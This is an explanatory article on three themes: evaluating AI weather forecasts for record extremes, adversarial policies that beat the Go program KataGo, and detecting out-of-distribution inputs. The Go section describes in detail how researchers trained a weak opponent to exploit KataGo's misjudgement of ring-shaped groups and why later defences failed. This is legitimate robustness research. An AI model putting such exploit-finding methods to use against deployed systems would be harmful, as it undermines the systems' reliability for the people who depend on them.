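The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town with a record of 38 °C has a 90% chance of 30 °C and a 10% chance of 40 °C. A model trained on squared error that had learned these odds exactly would forecast 31 °C, which is below the record and can't occur in this example. Some models use absolute error instead, which gives the median, here 30 °C. Both losses are poor proxies for what a warning service wants.

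HRES is a different kind of forecast. It simulates one possible future, which might be the 30 °C day or the 40 °C day.

The second part of the argument concerns the choice of test cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme encourages forecasters to exaggerate. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let

Y = M + E

where M is the predictable part of the weather and E the unpredictable part. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that forecasts M perfectly has the lowest squared error anyone could achieve. Now consider only the days on which Y turned out to be some value y. M and E have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of the total:

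mean of M given Y = y is y/2

On average, the forecast is too low by 1 when y = 2 and by 2 when y = 4. The shortfall grows linearly with y, as it did in the record study, but M has no upper limit. On days when the model forecasts 4, the outcome averages 4. The forecasts look too low only because the selection keeps the days on which the unpredictable part happened to be large.

Scoring only the extreme days can also give a worse forecast the better score. Suppose a second forecaster issues 2M instead of M. Over all days, the mean squared error is 2 for 2M and 1 for M. On days when Y = 4, however, it is 2 for 2M and 4.5 for M.

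Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, proved a more general version. For an ideal forecast of the mean, made with fixed information, raising the threshold for an "extreme" outcome never reduces the average shortfall. Underprediction that grows with the threshold is therefore not in itself evidence of a cap. They note that real curves mix many places and weather situations, so the proof doesn't determine their exact shape.

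This argument explains the AI models' shortfall better than it explains HRES's advantage. In the simple model, an ideal physics-based run would be M + E′, where E′ is a new random draw unrelated to E. On days when Y = 4, such a run also averages 2, and the added noise makes its squared error larger than M's. To do better on observed records, HRES must have had better information about the coming weather, produced extremes too readily, or been closer to the data used to score it. The AI models may also have muted extremes more than an ideal average would.

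Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem and made two checks. In the first, they selected cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. In the simple model, this removes the bias against M. If anything, it should put HRES at a disadvantage, because it favours cases in which the single run happened to come out high. HRES still had smaller errors.

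The second check used precision, the share of forecast records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that were forecast. The researchers shifted each model's forecasts up or down in steps and recalculated both measures, so an upward shift could compensate for muted extremes. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. These checks rule out the simplest form of the reply, though both depend on which data are treated as the truth.

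### Misses and false alarms

The lead author of the record study later worked with some of its critics on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022. All four started from the same ECMWF estimate of the atmosphere, and the researchers scored them against the same estimates. The table combines forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

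| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among heat forecasts | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | False alarms among wind forecasts | Wind records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

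HRES missed the fewest records, but it forecast 50% more heat records than occurred, and about two-thirds of its heat-record forecasts were wrong. A score calculated only on observed records leaves out those false alarms. On that score, HRES generally ranked first for heat, cold and wind, as it did in the original study.

A threshold-weighted score avoids the dilemma by keeping every case but counting only the part of the error that lies beyond a threshold fixed in advance. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides a version for squared error. For a high threshold t, forecast x and outcome y, the penalty is

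(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where the subscript + turns negative values into zero. If the outcome is 1 °C above the threshold and the forecast 1 °C below it, the penalty is 1. In the opposite case, a false alarm of the same size, it is 3. By this score, HRES was clearly the worst of the four at longer lead times. The score has its own bias, however, since the best forecast is still the mean, which is what the AI models learn. A city that would rather have three false heat warnings than miss one heatwave would weigh the errors differently.

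Biegert and colleagues then assessed the forecasts' informativeness and calibration separately. The models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's slightly less so. Most of the difference in their scores came from calibration. HRES forecast extremes too often for this score, and the AI models forecast them too rarely.

An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), removed the calibration differences before scoring. It replaced each single-number forecast with a probability distribution fitted to the outcomes that had followed similar forecasts at the same place. The only constraint was that higher forecasts had to give higher distributions. If a model often forecast 35 °C before days of 38 °C, the distribution for a 35 °C forecast would put more weight on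 38 °C. After this correction, GraphCast was better than HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall at every lead time tested. But the paper fitted the distributions to the same year's data it used for scoring, so the result shows what a forecaster might get from the model with a good correction, not that the uncorrected forecasts are good enough for warnings.

### Forecasts that state probabilities

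Newer AI models avoid much of this problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. In the earlier example, about one in ten forecasts in an ideal ensemble would show 40 °C. Weather services already run physics-based ensembles, so researchers can compare the AI ensembles with those directly.

The simplest score for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21. Always stating 100% gives 0.70, so exaggeration no longer pays. To judge severity as well, researchers use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

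∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here t is the record, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the second term is 1 when the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and three-quarters of an ensemble's members forecast 39 °C while the rest forecast 42 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the penalty is 0.75² × 2 = 1.125. If it stays at or below 40 °C, the penalty for the false alarm is 0.25² × 2 = 0.125. Both scores include days when no record is set, and lower values are better.

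Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, applied these scores to heat on land in 2022. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble. In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records exceeded every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all the physics ensemble's forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier.

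The miss rates exaggerate the difference in skill, because they again count only observed records. Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction fitted to earlier years. This cut its misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. Much of the problem was therefore that the raw ensemble's forecasts were spread too narrowly, which weather services can partly correct. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and it improved the Brier score by only 14%. The AI ensembles still did better than it on the scores that penalise false alarms.

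Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, moving the threshold progressively further beyond the old record. With the threshold at the record, all four had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics ensemble two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the models were 16–19% better at two days, but GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen, was 29% worse. Two of the three better models lost their advantage for the most extreme winds at long lead times.

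For heat, the gain grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two standard deviations above the record, with the standard deviation calculated from each month's highest temperatures over past years. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 observations went that far, neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave, and the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record occurred.

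The results for cold were different. When temperatures fell more than two standard deviations below the old record, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted penalty was 0.38 °C, about half the physics ensemble's 0.74 °C. In these cases, WeatherNext 2 was better than the ensemble at forecasting the extreme events that happened.

### When the reference data change the winner

Researchers also need a record of the actual weather, but no perfect global one exists. Most studies use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere that HRES starts from. The operational analysis comes from a newer physics model and has a finer grid, about 9 km compared with 31 km, so it shows more detail in mountains and along coasts. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

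Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the 2020 forecasts to measure the effect. The table gives the typical error two days ahead on records identified in ERA5. For each variable, both columns use the same forecasts and records and differ only in the data used to calculate the errors.

| Model | Heat, measured against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, measured against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
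|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES does by far the worst when forecasts are scored against ERA5 and by far the best when they are scored against the operational analysis. These AI models learned from ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, while HRES started from the operational analysis, so each does well against the data closest to it. The same reversal appeared when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a heat record, much as in Zhang and colleagues' first check. For observed wind records, changing the reference did not change which model did best.

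In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. This is fair in one respect, but it gave the models different sets of records to forecast. When they repeated the test with operational AI models and scored every model against the operational analysis, HRES again performed best, though that analysis is the reference closest to HRES.

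Weather stations provide a partly independent check, because none of the models trained on station data directly, although both ECMWF datasets draw on it. Against 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. This supports their main result, though the advantage is smaller. WeatherNext 2 also missed a larger share of records than in the main result, with 50% to 52% of station records above every ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

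The two ensemble studies seem to disagree about whether the physics ensemble forecasts heat records too often. Wessel and colleagues divide observed records by forecast ones and report a ratio of 1.48 three days ahead, which means the ensemble forecast only about two-thirds as many records as occurred. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast by observed extreme heat and report a ratio of 8.31 two days ahead, which means the ensemble forecast extreme heat far too often.

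The difference remains when both ratios are written with the same quantity on top, but they describe different events. The first covers any heat record, while the second covers only temperatures two standard deviations beyond the record, of which 28 were observed. An ensemble can forecast too few ordinary records and still forecast too many enormous ones. Time of day also matters, because Wessel and colleagues set separate records for each hour, and their three-day forecasts were for nighttime over most land, when the physics ensemble underestimated heat records most.

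The studies also scored forecasts against different data, the operational analysis in the first and ERA5 in the second. This difference alone can't explain the surplus of extreme heat, because the operational analysis had even fewer such cases than ERA5, 21 compared with 28. A mismatch between ECMWF's current model and the record thresholds might explain it. Both studies took their old records from ERA5, and where the model runs warmer than ERA5, it can exceed an ERA5 record by a wide margin without forecasting weather that is unusual for that model.

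### How much of the extrapolation claim survives?

The evidence no longer supports the broad claim that AI models can't forecast beyond past extremes. Even an ideal average forecast would fall further short of more extreme events, and several AI ensembles have beaten the leading physics ensemble on record heat and cold. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits don't currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than physics-based ones.

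A local record is also a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears, because a single network learns from the whole globe, and a temperature that is new for London may be ordinary in Madrid. FourCastNet transferred what it had learned about cyclones from one ocean to another, which suggests that training on the whole globe helps. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, perhaps because comparable storms had occurred elsewhere.

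The remaining evidence of failure concerns events with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data. The scoring dispute doesn't weaken Sun and colleagues' experiment, because every version of FourCastNet was tested on the same 20 storms, and the versions trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well. None of the 2026 studies described here removed extreme events from the training data and retrained a newer model, so they can't show whether an AI ensemble would pass the same test. Sun and colleagues expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but for now that is an extrapolation too.

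The evidence of a weakness in AI models is also better for strong winds than for extreme temperatures. HRES kept its advantage on observed wind records whichever reference the researchers used, but the results were less consistent when they chose cases based on the forecasts.

Forecasts of tropical cyclones show a similar split between a storm's position and its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, they compared how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics ensemble on about 90% of these storms, and the operational version of GenCast did better on 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.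 The spread of the AI ensembles was also unreliable.

These weak winds may come from the ERA5 training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. FGN and GenCast reproduced the link between low pressure and strong wind well, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. Their storm strengths were close to those in ERA5, even though both models were further trained on the operational analysis. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still forecast storms that were too weak.

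## Why can a superhuman Go program lose to a weak opponent?

A superhuman Go program can lose to a weak opponent that deliberately exploits its flaws. KataGo, the leading publicly available Go program, is much stronger than the best human players. But researchers have trained an opponent that beat it in almost every game, even though that opponent loses to amateurs. It wins by steering the game into a kind of position that was rare in KataGo's training and that KataGo badly misjudges.

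KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone handicap, an advantage worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap.

### Learning from games against itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

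For each position, KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning and gives a probability for each possible next move. Before choosing a move, the program searches ahead through promising sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move. KataGo learns by playing itself. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search rated highly, and its winning estimates towards the actual results of the games.

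KataGo's training reward is winning, which is the developers' actual goal rather than a proxy for it. The problem is its training distribution, which consists almost entirely of positions from games it plays against itself. If the network rarely chooses moves that lead to a certain shape, few training games will contain it. Both sides also share the same misjudgements. If the network rates an endangered group as safe, neither side is likely to attack or defend it, so the group may well survive, and the result will seem to confirm the mistake. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real training run is not guaranteed to get there.

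Groups that form a closed ring are one such shape. KataGo's creator, David Wu, wrote in the online discussion *there are probably no superhuman go ais* that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. He suspected that the network had learned to count liberties by passing a running total between neighbouring stones, and that this method works in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, the total could travel round and include the same liberties again, which would make the group look safer than it is. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was the cause.

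### Training an opponent to find the weakness

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to make a particular opponent perform badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023; first posted in 2022) trained one against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. They could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but did not use its weights.

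The new opponent played repeatedly against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues began with early, weaker versions of KataGo. As the new opponent started to win, they moved on to stronger versions, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

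The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The game then ended with KataGo behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the next opponent found the weakness with rings.

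In a typical game, this opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but it doesn't. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of games. It lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million. These last two results come from only 50 games each and are uncertain by 10 percentage points or more. More search helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

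The opponent that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily, and its training took only 10% to 14% as much computing as KataGo's, depending on the estimate. Its high win rate therefore suggests that KataGo has a specific flaw. The win rate alone would not prove this, since a better player would also beat KataGo.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the weak opponent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

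Other Go programs share the flaw. With no further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against them. People have also used the method by hand against both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

### Three attempts at a defence

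The most obvious remedy is adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to the training data. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against that network, and it won 47% of games even when the network used 4,096 visits.

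In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They judged each one by training new opponents against it, since a defence that blocks an old attack may not block a new one. The table gives results for opponents that used ring attacks.

| Network attacked | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the network's | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | Opponent's wins at 65,536 visits |
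|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known weak positions | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Network with a transformer design | 467% | – | 78% |

The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 one, even though its training had included positions from the attack that beat the earlier network. Tseng and colleagues used a different opponent for each network, and the win rates depend partly on how good an attack each opponent found, so the result doesn't mean that the extra training made KataGo easier to beat.

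The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another new opponent got it to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that move illegal. This opponent won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, still a superhuman level of search, but did less well when KataGo searched more. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so missing information did not cause the failure. The rule rarely affects the best move, which may be why the network hadn't learned when the rule matters.

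For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the opponent, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that opponent at 256 visits, but training the opponent again usually produced a new attack that worked. All these attacks used rings, but they varied in the ring's size and position or the stones inside it. A human would find the variations about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one did not reliably help it against the next.

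The nine rounds offered some protection. A separately trained opponent that had not seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games when the final network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened ordinary play, and the final network lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

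The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, whose small filters might struggle to recognise a large ring, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of top human professionals, but it also lost to a ring attack. Even the original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

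This rules out convolution as the only cause and makes self-play a more likely one, because all these programs share it. However, this test was easier for the attacker than the others were. The transformer had received little training, and the attacker's total training took more than four times as much computing as the transformer's. Much of that computing went into the original attack on KataGo, though, and adapting the attack to the transformer took less than training the transformer had.

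### KataGo since 2024

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work to fix blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. In April 2026, the project began using a large new network for self-play. On 29 July, just after Shin's match, it announced its first official release to support transformers. The project described the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and said its main training run would switch to them.

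There seems to be no published test of newly trained opponents against these networks. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz (2026, *go lives*) that the well-known ring attack no longer works and played no part in Shin's victories. He believes many other weaknesses exist, though they may be harder for people to understand. The original attack had also stopped working by May 2023, but new versions still succeeded a year later. It is therefore unclear whether the current networks are robust or nobody has seriously tried to beat them this way recently.

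### Average performance and the worst case

KataGo's record looks contradictory only if one number has to describe both its usual performance and its performance against the most damaging opponent. Let w(o) be its win rate against opponent o, and P(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

average-case performance = sum over all opponents of P(o) × w(o)

worst-case performance = the lowest w(o) among the opponents considered

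Opponents and positions that KataGo almost never meets have little effect on its average result, however badly it plays against them. Suppose a dangerous ring arises by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game. KataGo then loses only 0.01% of its ordinary games to this flaw, and a test of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of containing no ring. But an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game will win nearly every game.

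The worst case also depends on which opponents count. A perfect player would beat any imperfect program, so researchers usually ask how little compute it takes to train an opponent that wins, or whether the program makes losing blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid. The program's win rate against any one attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case win rate, because a better attack may exist. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the program is safe.

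Most tests of distribution shift measure average performance. When researchers test an X-ray model at a new hospital, the patients may differ from those in the training data, but nobody picked them to make the model fail. Scoring the model on its worst group of patients is stricter, but the researchers still choose the groups. In the Go experiments, the opponent used the target model's behaviour to find unfamiliar positions that would make it lose.

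The 97% loss rate therefore doesn't predict how often a model will fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. But the Go results show that a model can perform excellently on average and still have a large, simple error that goes unnoticed for years. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals used it to study, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. The failed defences also suggest that training on known mistakes may not fix close variations of them, which could matter in hospitals as well as in Go.

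Go programs also fail on unfamiliar positions when nobody has set out to beat them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post about KataGo's development, reported that strong programs failed almost completely on a famous problem from an old Japanese collection because its shapes were so unusual. On boards with more than 30 lines on each side, KataGo's official networks start to play nonsensically, and a version with months of extra training for large boards beats them almost every time. In both cases the programs lose their skill, unlike agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong aim.

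## Can a model or its operator tell when a prediction should not be trusted?

A model or its operator can sometimes tell, but it depends on whether the operator wants to detect an unfamiliar input (one unlike the training data), a wrong prediction, or a change in the incoming data as a whole. Each of these can occur without the others, so a test for one doesn't necessarily cover the rest, though people often use it as if it did. A network may correctly read an X-ray from a scanner that was absent from its training data, then miss a faint pneumonia on an image much like thousands it was trained on. If a hospital's patients are suddenly all over 80, its mix of images has changed even though no single image looks odd.

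### Scoring one input for unfamiliarity

Most detectors reuse a classifier that somebody has already trained. For each input, the classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The simplest detector takes the highest of these probabilities and raises an alert if it falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this maximum softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. When they gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC (which these papers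 call AUROC) here measures how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUC was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do logits of 5 and −3. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also reflects their overall level. In its simplest form it is

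E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

This gives about −10 for the first pair and −5 for the second. A higher energy counts as less familiar because training pushes up the correct class's logit on familiar inputs, which lowers their energy. In one example, a network's confidence was 1.00 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on an unfamiliar picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

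However, the training loss does not guarantee this pattern. Adding the same constant to every logit for an input leaves its probabilities and its loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on.

A third method works with the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, along with a covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. For an input with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

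d² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Σ⁻¹ puts the features on a common scale, much like measuring each one in standard deviations. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to d² in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

Besides AUC, researchers often report the false-positive rate at 95%. In most of these papers, this is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. It can also mean the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alert when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

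Liu and colleagues used the first definition. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 51% of unfamiliar images passed with softmax and 33% with energy, averaged over six collections. Energy raised the average AUC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered the AUC on two of the six collections. In a similar test with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues caught 32% with softmax and 55% with the plain Mahalanobis distance. They reached 96% by also using features from earlier layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it.

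### What a classifier has no reason to learn

All these scores come from a network that learned only to tell its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic flaw. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

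Li and colleagues estimated how much this limits detection in general by training a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't train on the unfamiliar images. On a difficult test, the classifier still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUC, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. They treat this shortfall as a limit on any detector that uses those features, although a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

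Scores based on confidence can also mistake ambiguous familiar images for unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk with a lamp on it may have two correct labels, so a good classifier should be unsure which to choose. On ImageNet photographs with several possible labels, such scores separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

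Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, where familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same likelihood to −2 and 2, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Flagging the least likely values gives an AUC of about 0.86, while flagging the highest values gives 0.92. But choosing to flag only high values requires knowing something about the unfamiliar data.

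Developers can supply that knowledge by adding an "anything else" class, but they have to guess which unfamiliar inputs will appear. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Detectors on medical images

An extra class for unfamiliar inputs can work very well when those inputs are likely to be obviously different. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the medical AI company VUNO trained models to separate standard colour photographs of the retina from other images, such as brain scans, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Both a neural network and a much simpler method reached an AUC of 1.000. The simpler method used 39 measurements, including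 how round the bright area was and whether the corners were dark. Two of the four datasets in the "external" test also appear among the training sources, so the test is less independent than its name implies. The task is still clearly easy, and the filter would be useful for catching mix-ups, but a clinic could not use it to determine whether the diagnostic model would work on retinal photographs from a new camera.

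*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested harder cases, comparing 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs on classifiers for three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue, surgical instruments in video and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The study grouped each task's unfamiliar data by how far they were from the training data. The brain-scan classifier, for example, received scans from a different scanner, scans of people with strokes or tumours, and scans of hearts and abdomens.

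The methods that do best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on these images, so a developer can't rely on a general ranking to choose a detector for a specialised model. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the mildest shifts separate because a hospital may want an alert about a new scanner even if the correct labels are the same. Other researchers would rather the classifier handled the new scanner well than have a detector flag it.

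### How often is an alert right?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. A detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones would produce 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct.

On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be right. Its AUC would be the same in both settings. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alerts that are right.

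The table shows the effect of changing each rate when 1% of inputs are unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 5% | 12% |
| 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

The first row shows the energy score's average detection rate in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Cutting false alarms would greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct, whereas catching every unfamiliar input would increase it only slightly. But these benchmarks usually fix the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so one familiar input in 20 always triggers an alert.

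If an alert means a quick second look by a radiologist, 16% may be good enough, since 590 checks would find 95 unfamiliar images. It is probably too low if an alert stops a production line. An unfamiliar image may still have received the right diagnosis, so the share of alerts that lead to a corrected error could be well below 16%.

### Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

An operator who cares mainly about wrong predictions can look instead at how well the model's probabilities match its results. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

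ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60% of predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40% have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends somewhat on how researchers draw the groups, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a group can cancel out. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't help identify which patients have it.

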